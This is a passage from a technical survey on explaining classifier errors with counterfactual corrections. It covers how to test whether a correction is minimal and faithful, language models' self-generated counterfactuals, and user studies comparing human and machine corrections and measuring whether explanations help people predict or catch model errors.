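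Both ways of dividing the change among the features are legitimate. Integration needs gradients, but it evaluates only inputs between the original and the correction. Shapley values also depend on inputs that mix old and new feature values, and some of these mixtures may be unrealistic. Calculating Shapley values exactly for 41 changed features would take about two trillion model runs, though sampling random orders takes far fewer. If the two methods disagree strongly, the features interact, and reporting them as a group would be better than choosing one set of percentages.

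### Repeating the search

Another check is to search again from different starting points. If any run finds a shorter valid correction, the earlier one was not the nearest. The starting point can matter a lot. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* reports that ordinary gradient descent converged to the exact minimum when it started a small step from the original image towards that minimum.

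A different algorithm is also worth trying, because the best one can depend on how distance is measured. On a wide network that classifies cells by their gene activity, the gradient attack with bisection came within 5% of the best known distance in every case for L2 and L∞. The graphics-card version of DASH, the search by Pal and colleagues, did so in 76.0% of cases for L2 and 87.3% for L∞. For L1, however, DASH did so in 72.0% of cases, and the best of the other methods in only 28.7%.

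Different lists do not always mean that a search has failed, because an unstable list can accurately describe an irregular boundary. For example, with the score $\min(c, e)$, connections at $(1.00, 1.02)$ and $(1.02, 1.00)$ are almost identical, but their exact nearest corrections change different features. Bilkhoo and colleagues measured how much corrections vary when the input changes slightly. For an MLP trained on Californian house prices, the exact nearest corrections had a sensitivity of 4.18, compared with 0.16 for the method of Wachter and colleagues. On the German credit data, the exact corrections were less sensitive, at 0.009 compared with 0.025.

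Changing the distance measure should change the ranked list of features, since L1 favours a few large changes and L2 many small ones. A feature that ranks high under both is less likely to do so because of the choice of distance. But agreement between the lists doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, because every run can miss the same feature if the model's gradient for it is zero at all the starting points.

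### Random weights

An engineer can replace the model's learned weights with random ones and search again for the nearest input with the other label. If the ranked list barely changes, it must reflect something other than what the model has learned, such as the distance measure, the range limits or a separate model of realistic data.

The covariance-based distance, $Q = \Sigma^{-1}$, can fail this test even for linear models. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.95, and one model uses only the first feature while another uses only the second. With $Q = I$, each model's correction changes only the feature it uses. With $Q = \Sigma^{-1}$, the correction changes the first and second features in the ratio 1 to 0.95 for the first model and 0.95 to 1 for the second. These proportions are nearly the same, although the models share no features.

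Scores from a random network can be much larger or smaller than the original ones, so it is better to compare rankings than sizes, and to use several random networks. Passing this test is weak evidence, since a list can depend on the weights and still be wrong. In the earlier network, the gradient wrongly pointed to duration when the nearest correction mostly changed the logins, and that error came directly from the weights.

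### A model with a known answer

One can also run the whole procedure on a linear classifier trained on the same data, where a formula or a standard solver gives the exact correction. For the three-feature model, the search should return $(\tfrac13, -\tfrac23, -\tfrac23)$ with at most a slight overshoot. This comparison will usually expose a reversed sign, a forgotten scaling step or a mistake in handling categories.

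Failing this test is a serious problem, but passing it shows little about networks, because a linear model has only one activation region. Small networks solvable by hand are a useful additional test. For the duration and logins network just mentioned, with $s = 3 - x_1 - 10\max(0, x_2 - 1)$, the search should end near $(0.13, 1.29)$, not at $(3, 0)$.

### Sampling the inputs closer than the correction

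If a corrected sample is the nearest input with a different label, every closer input must keep the original label, which for a misclassified input is the model's wrong prediction. Dasgupta and colleagues propose testing this by drawing inputs from the ball around $x_0$ whose radius is the length of the correction. They call the share of these inputs that keep the label "sufficiency", which is 1 for a true nearest counterfactual. With more than two classes, a closer input disproves the correction only if the model gives it the true class.

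The number of draws needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of features. About 740 draws are enough to estimate the share that keep the label to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If 300 draws all keep the label, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of draws would change it.

The result depends on where the draws come from. Dasgupta and colleagues use the distribution of inputs the model will receive in practice. Real records within the ball may be rare, but if the model assigns even one to the true class, that record is a closer correction than the one being tested. Checking the training data for such records takes little compute.

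Drawing artificial points evenly from the ball is a poor way to check for a closer correction when there are many features. Suppose the boundary is flat and the correction is 20% too long. With two features, about 4% of the ball lies beyond the boundary, so a few hundred draws will almost certainly include a point there. With 41 features, the number in NSL-KDD, only about one point in a trillion lies beyond it. Sampling then measures how uniform the neighbourhood is, but it can't establish that a correction is minimal. A search that follows the gradient is much more likely to find a closer correction.

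#### Whether the same list goes with the same label

Dasgupta and colleagues also define consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation have the same predicted label. They measured it for DiCE's counterfactuals on six datasets. When the explanation was the whole corrected sample, consistency was between 0 and 0.20, mainly because hardly any explanations were repeated and their estimator scores unique explanations as zero. When they kept only the direction of each change, consistency was 0.91 on census income data and 0.89 on bank marketing data, but only 0.14 on chess positions.

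Chance could explain part of the high scores on the census data, because about three-quarters of the people belong to the lower income class and two random records therefore have the same label more than 60% of the time. A high score also doesn't show that the explanation is specific to an error. Consistency is perfect for a two-class linear model without range limits, even though errors get the same list as correct predictions with the same label.

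The scores also vary with the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different proportions of high earners, a different explanation method ranked first in each group. Misclassified inputs are an unusual population, so scores from ordinary test data may not apply to them.

### Corrections that match what the model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues edited an image of a 9 in three very different ways, and their MLP classified all three results as 7s. Rerunning the MLP therefore cannot show which edit best reflects what it has learned about sevens. Altmeyer and colleagues propose comparing each edited image with samples drawn from the model itself.

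To draw a sample, they start from a random input and repeatedly change it to raise the model's raw score for the target class $\hat{y}$, adding noise at each step. The energy $E(x \mid \hat{y})$ is minus this raw score, or logit, so each step lowers the energy on average:

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon_j^2}{2}\nabla E(x_j\mid \hat{y}) + \epsilon_j r_j,$$

where $\epsilon_j$ sets the step size and $r_j$ is random noise. After many steps, the results form a set $\hat{X}$ that approximates what the model has learned about the class. The unfaithfulness of a corrected sample is its average distance from this set:

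$$U(\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{|\hat{X}|}\sum_{x\in\hat{X}} \mathrm{dist}(\hat{x}, x).$$

Their measure of implausibility is the same average, but with real training examples of the target class in place of $\hat{X}$.

#### The ECCCo method

Altmeyer and colleagues also introduce a search method, ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), which minimises

$$L(x',\hat{y}) + \lambda_1 d(x_0,x') + \lambda_2 E(x'\mid\hat{y}) + \lambda_3\Omega(x').$$

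The classification loss $L$ and the distance $d$ are the usual two terms. The energy term favours inputs with a high raw score for the target class. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to produce a set of labels likely to contain the true one. The set contains more labels when the model is less certain, and $\Omega$ grows with the size of the set.

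The table compares ECCCo with the method of Wachter and colleagues and with REVISE, which searches within a separate generative model of the data. ECCCo+ is a variant that searches in a compressed version of the features. Each cell gives unfaithfulness, then implausibility, and lower is better for both.

| Data and model | Wachter and colleagues | REVISE | ECCCo | ECCCo+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, MLPs | 4.04; 1.13 | 3.96; 0.58 | 3.69; 1.94 | 3.88; 1.20 |
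| House prices, joint energy models | 1.71; 0.99 | 1.39; 0.59 | 1.40; 0.69 | 1.28; 0.60 |
| Credit, MLPs | 4.10; 0.95 | 4.09; 0.63 | 3.84; 2.13 | 3.79; 1.81 |
| Digits, one MLP | 0.247; 0.344 | 0.248; 0.301 | 0.243; 0.420 | 0.246; 0.306 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.249; 0.335 | 0.248; 0.301 | 0.248; 0.387 | 0.248; 0.310 |

Joint energy models learn to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. For these models, ECCCo's counterfactuals were 18% less unfaithful than those of Wachter and colleagues, and also more plausible. For the ordinary MLPs, they were less unfaithful but less plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives realistic counterfactuals only if the model has learned a realistic representation of the data, which would make ECCCo a useful check on the model. On digits, though, ECCCo reduced unfaithfulness by less than 2%.

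#### Objections to the measure

ECCCo has an advantage on this measure because it lowers the energy of its counterfactuals, and the samples used for comparison also have low energy. A lower score therefore mostly confirms that the search achieved its objective.

A more basic problem is that the model's predictions do not determine the energy. Adding the same function of the input to every class's raw score leaves the probabilities and labels unchanged but changes the energy, and hence the samples. The same correction can therefore have different unfaithfulness scores under two networks that always give the same probabilities. For a linear classifier, the energy falls without limit in one direction, so the samples drift away unless they are kept within a range. Altmeyer and colleagues report that the energy term sometimes makes ECCCo overshoot unless they regularise it carefully.

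The measure also favors corrections that resemble the model's typical members of the target class, rather than the smallest change. The nearest corrected sample can describe the boundary exactly and still be far from those members. Altmeyer and colleagues found that corrections closer to the original input tended to be less faithful in their sense. A low score is therefore not a reason to reject a correction when an engineer wants to know which small change would have prevented an error.

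Bilkhoo and colleagues, who developed a rival method, object to ECCCo's use of conformal prediction. The guarantee of conformal prediction requires the new input to be statistically interchangeable with the held-out examples, and an input produced by a search is not. ECCCo also penalises large label sets without ruling them out. On the German credit data, it produced the intended label in 79% of cases.

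Bilkhoo and colleagues' own method, CONFEX, uses an exact solver and accepts a counterfactual only if the label set contains the target class alone. It calibrates the sets on nearby examples so that the guarantee holds approximately near each counterfactual. On the house price data, CONFEX had a plausibility score of 0.72 and ECCCo had −0.61 (higher is better here). But they chose the CONFEX setting that gave the most plausible results, and their comparison does not test ECCCo's main claim because it does not measure unfaithfulness.

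### When language models correct their own inputs

A user can ask a language model to edit an input so that the model would answer differently, then give it the edited input in a new conversation to see whether its answer changes. Most studies of such edits explain the model's decisions in general, not only its errors.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven models to edit inputs from six datasets so that their own answers would change to a specified one. The edits usually worked, but on school mathematics problems most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. One model, asked to revise a problem so that its answer would become 25, wrote a problem whose correct answer was 22 and then answered 26. Success rates on these problems rose significantly when the earlier exchange stayed in the conversation, so a fair test needs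 to present the revised problem in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured how close the edits were to the minimum. They used small tables containing every combination of two to four features, so they could run the model on every input and find the nearest one with a different answer. On income data, an average of 97% of the edits were valid when they asked for any counterfactual, compared with 36% when they asked for the smallest one. Across all the data, the models found an exact minimum 3% of the time with the first request and 15% with the second. More capable models did not do clearly better.

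Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate, the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Asking a model to name the important words first produced the edits closest to human annotations in 15 of 20 settings. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this made the edits less faithful, but their results were mixed, with a higher success rate than the plain request in 11 settings and a lower one in nine.

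*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to explaining errors. A separate AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes edits to the prompt and measures their effect over 30 responses. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that returns random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in only 1 of 30. Over that many responses, the difference is unlikely to be chance, so this is good evidence that the names contributed to the error. Training models on the results of such experiments also made them better at predicting which edits would change their behaviour.

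*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a less demanding test, in which an observer predicts the model's answer to a related input with and without the model's explanation. It reports that the explanations improve the observer's predictions. This is compatible with the failures above, since an explanation can improve predictions without showing exactly where the answer changes.

### A protocol for a single error

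1. Confirm the true label. Convert the corrected sample into a real record and run the model on it. If the label is wrong, discard the correction. For a language model, use a new conversation and about 30 responses.
2. Check whether the model assigns any closer training record to the true class. Then search from at least ten starting points and with a second algorithm, and keep the shortest valid correction.
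3. Give an exact solver a fixed time limit. Report the length of the correction together with the exact minimum or the best lower bound.
4. Report each feature's share of the score change. For an MLP, compute the shares by integration and with Shapley values, and group features if the two disagree.
5. Fix the features with the smallest shares at their original values and search again. If the correction becomes only slightly longer, leave them off the list.
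6. Repeat the search with a second distance, and mark the features that rank high with both.
7. Do the same for some correctly classified inputs with the same predicted label. If their lists look the same, describe the result as a property of the model, not of the error.
8. Once for each search method, run it on a linear model and a small network with known answers. Once for each model, repeat the search with random weights.

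## Studies comparing machine corrections with human ones

A correction can pass every test against the model and still make no sense to the engineer who reads it. Delaney and colleagues asked people to correct the same errors that four algorithms corrected, to find out what people would change.

### How people correct a misclassified image

Delaney and colleagues used two convolutional image classifiers. One classified handwritten digits with 98.93% accuracy, and they picked 50 of its 107 test errors at random. The other sorted quick sketches into bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas with 97.02% accuracy, and they picked 30 of its 447 errors.

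Forty-two computer science students edited the digits and five edited the drawings. They saw each image with the network's label and the true label, and used a pen and eraser on a screen to change the image so that the network would label it correctly. Half of the digit group had a stricter instruction to make the smallest possible changes.

Min-Edit, the first of the four algorithms, is Wachter and colleagues' search for a small change to the image. CEM-PN and VLK also look for small changes, but they penalise images that an autoencoder trained on the data reproduces badly. VLK also pulls the image towards an average of nearby examples from the correct class. Revise, the generative-model search that Altmeyer and colleagues also tested, can change the whole image.

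Delaney and colleagues averaged all the participants' versions of each image to get one human correction to compare with each algorithm's. The human edits to the digits were larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK by both L1 and L2 distance. Telling people to make the smallest possible changes made their edits smaller, but still larger than those of the three algorithms. Revise's changes were larger than the human ones by L1 and about the same size by L2.

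Averaging can't have produced this result, because an average of several edited images is never farther from the original than those images are on average. The comparison may even understate the size of human edits. The drawing tool is a more likely source of bias, since people with a pen and an eraser cannot make slight changes to hundreds of pixels. They also had no gradients to guide them.

People and algorithms also made different kinds of changes. The network that classified drawings had labelled a helicopter as a mushroom, and people corrected this by adding rotor blades. Three of the algorithms made imperceptible changes to a few pixels, and Revise found no correction. People also completed an unfinished pizza that the network had labelled as a mushroom. On both datasets, the human edits were closer than any algorithm's to typical members of the correct class, according to a similarity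 measure based on the network's gradients.

The table also shows confidence and typicality. Confidence is the network's average probability for the correct class over many runs, each with some units switched off at random. The typicality score compares an image with its nearest neighbours in the data, and a higher score means the image is more typical.

| Correction by | Confidence, digits | Confidence, drawings | Typicality, digits | Typicality, drawings |
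|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Human corrections score much higher on confidence than machine ones, but a search for the smallest change is supposed to end near the decision boundary, where confidence is low. The averages of 0.19 and 0.16 for CEM-PN and Revise are a more serious problem. With five kinds of drawing, the most probable class always has a probability of at least 0.2, so some corrections by these two methods no longer received the right label when units were switched off. Revise and VLK score higher than people on typicality in both datasets, so whether human edits are more representative depends on the measure.

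Averaging matters more for confidence than for distance, because an average of 42 drawings of a 5 may be a cleaner 5 than any one person drew. Delaney and colleagues do not report how many individual edits the network accepted. The participants were all computer science students, and five people are too few for more than a pilot. The images were also simple and familiar. Most people know what a picture of a helicopter is missing, but they would not know what to add to a chest X-ray or a network record.

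### Agreement with people and faithfulness to the model

The students knew about digits and helicopters but not about the networks. Someone who has never seen a digit classifier can usually correct its error on a 5 by drawing the 5 more clearly, almost regardless of what caused the error, because the network classifies nearly all clear digits correctly.

Suppose a stray dot near the tail had made the network misclassify the helicopter. Adding rotor blades might still correct the label, but the engineer would learn nothing about the dot. People could have erased such a dot, but they added pixels more often than they removed them. If an algorithm also adds rotor blades, this is evidence that people will understand its correction, but not that the correction reflects what caused the error.

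A faithful correction can look wrong to people, as the changes of race in the law-school network do. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) distinguishes image editing, which is meant to produce a good picture, from counterfactual explanation, which has to expose the model's flaws, such as reliance on the background.

A useful explanation has to be both faithful to the model and understandable to people. Delaney and colleagues hold that imperceptible changes fail as explanations because nobody can use them, whatever they may show about the network. They are right that an engineer cannot repair a model with a list of changes that makes no sense to anyone. But a machine correction's agreement with human ones is evidence only that it is understandable.

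Their study also didn't directly test how people use explanations. They conclude that people prefer explanations close to typical members of the correct class, but the participants made corrections and never chose between explanations or used them.

### A sparse linear layer on a deep network

Simplifying part of a model can make a faithful explanation easier to understand. A deep image classifier usually ends in a linear layer, whose inputs are a few thousand numbers called deep features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the earlier layers and retrained the last one with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features were enough for each class. For a standard network, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

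To explain an error, they compute how much each feature favoured the wrong class $p$ over the true class $t$:

$$\gamma_i = (w_{p,i} - w_{t,i})\, f_i(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ for the image. They then set the feature with the highest $\gamma_i$ to zero. If the label becomes correct, they have found a correction that changes a single deep feature. This worked for 26% of the errors in the network they used for their human study (the main text gives a figure of over 30%).

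They showed crowd workers 1,330 of these misclassified images without naming either class. Beside each image were two synthetic pictures, each showing the pattern that most strongly activates one feature. One was for the feature that most favoured the true class, and the other was for the feature that had tipped the decision or, as a control, a random feature. Workers said the decisive feature's pattern was present in 70.7% of the images, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. They judged it a better match than the true class's pattern in 60.1% of the images, compared with 10.6% for a random feature.

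The 70.7% applies only to errors that one feature could correct. It comes to about 18% of all the network's errors. The control was also easy to beat, because a random feature may not be active in the image. A harder test would use correctly classified images and show the top feature for the runner-up class.

In this hybrid of a linear and a deep model, the features' contributions to the scores add up exactly, the list of features is short, and the explanation describes the model that makes the predictions, not an approximation of it. But the explanation doesn't show how the pixels activated a feature. A synthetic picture shows what activates the feature most strongly, which may not be what activated it in this photograph. To check, an engineer would have to remove the pattern from the photograph and run the whole network again. Wong and colleagues added patterns instead, for a few chosen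 images. When they pasted in water, for example, the model changed its label to "snorkel".

The human study also used a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because the synthetic pictures for ordinary networks are often hard to read. The network's accuracy with the sparse layer was only 57.65%. Newer techniques may make such a network less necessary, since *VITAL* (2025) reports clearer pictures in a study with 58 people.

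A network with a new last layer is a different model, so an explanation of its errors may not fit the original. In one test, Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to toxic comments that a language classifier had correctly flagged. The version with a new, sparse last layer then labelled 74.4% of them non-toxic, and the original labelled 62.2% non-toxic. The original largely shared this weakness, but an engineer would have to check whether it does in each case.

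### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Testing whether people can predict a model's output is stricter than asking whether they recognise a pattern. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for an input from its explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what an engineer needs from a correction.

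Wong and colleagues showed workers five features that the model used for an unnamed class, then asked which of three images the model would give the highest probability for that class. Workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original one. Guessing would give 33.3%. A short list of features helped, though it described a class rather than an individual error.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 2026) varied how faithful the explanations were. Two hundred people predicted how a simulated classifier would label a curve. The label depended on whether the curve had a peak or a valley at one hidden place. Four groups saw heatmaps that overlapped this place by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and their accuracy was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The heatmaps looked equally good in all four groups,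 so looking convincing did not make up for marking the wrong place.

Even with fully faithful heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people reached 80% accuracy, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Much of the problem did not show up in self-ratings, since 37% of the people with the worst heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with the best.

The simulated classifier never made an error, so its explanations were right about both the model and the task. Baer and colleagues point out that if a model has learned a false cue, a faithful explanation is right about the model but wrong about the task. Their experiment does not show whether people would notice this, and it had no group without explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) did include that comparison, and reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's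 outputs than no explanation.

Counterfactuals have not done well in tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with help from a model. Each group saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or a range of counterfactual values. When people later had to predict the model's prices without help, no group did significantly better than another.

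The ranges did help people estimate the true price while they could see the model's prediction, and made them more willing to let the model decide. Single counterfactuals had no significant effect on people's estimates or their willingness to let the model decide. Röber and colleagues call the ranges superior, but they found no significant differences among the three types of explanation, only between ranges and no explanation.

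Explanations can also raise confidence much more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's own explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

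An engineer who uses corrected samples already knows which predictions are wrong. But if explanations of wrong predictions look as convincing as explanations of correct ones, they are unlikely to reveal much about what went wrong.

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with explanations that, like those of Wong and colleagues, use deep features feeding a linear last layer. It rearranges these features so that each responds to a more distinct pattern, without changing the network's output, and illustrates each with training images. Sixty people per dataset saw images with explanations and judged whether the network was right. They recognised 63.7% of the correct predictions and 44.7% of the wrong ones on ImageNet, and 61.1% and 29.4% respectively on bird photographs.

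On birds, people accepted 71% of the wrong predictions but only 61% of the right ones, so the explanations did not help them tell the two apart. Results for other methods were similar. With Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, people recognised 72.4% of the correct predictions on birds as correct, but only 32.8% of the wrong ones as wrong. Borycki and colleagues took those figures from earlier work and had no group without explanations, so the comparison is only rough.

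In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. They switched somewhat more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), but the rate of switching to wrong answers was still high. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. The paper recommends making users actively look for reasons why the AI might be wrong.

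Studies based on ratings are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images above two other kinds of explanation for understanding, trust and satisfaction. It also describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the further gain was not significant.

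In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians to rate three types of explanation for a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate. One type was counterfactuals, made with the method of Ates and colleagues, which swaps in whole time series. Clinicians said that all three types increased their trust and understanding, feature contributions most of all. But the model correctly classified all five cases in the study, which were high-risk cases checked by an expert, so the study did not test whether the explanations would also increase trust in wrong predictions. That would be dangerous on a ward.

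People can help repair a model when they have a specific task. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, studied models that first score an image on a set of concepts, then compute the label from the scores. Six people marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the label, such as a beach in a bird classifier. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, such as waterbirds on land.

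| Model and images | Original | Marked concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | Retrained using the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deleting the marked concepts made the second model, Post-hoc CBM, much worse. It had only 10 to 30 concepts, and Enouen and Galhotra suggest that it had relied on the false cue instead of the relevant concepts. Ordinary retraining let new background concepts replace the deleted ones. The method in the last column uses the marks to reweight and alter the training images so that the background no longer predicts the label. It did best in all four cases, though its results for Post-hoc CBM on birds varied widely between sessions.

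These people knew they were looking for irrelevant concepts, and the false cues were obvious. When a language model marked the concepts for Post-hoc CBM instead, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 58.3% on birds and 87.5% on MetaShift, about as good as when people marked them.
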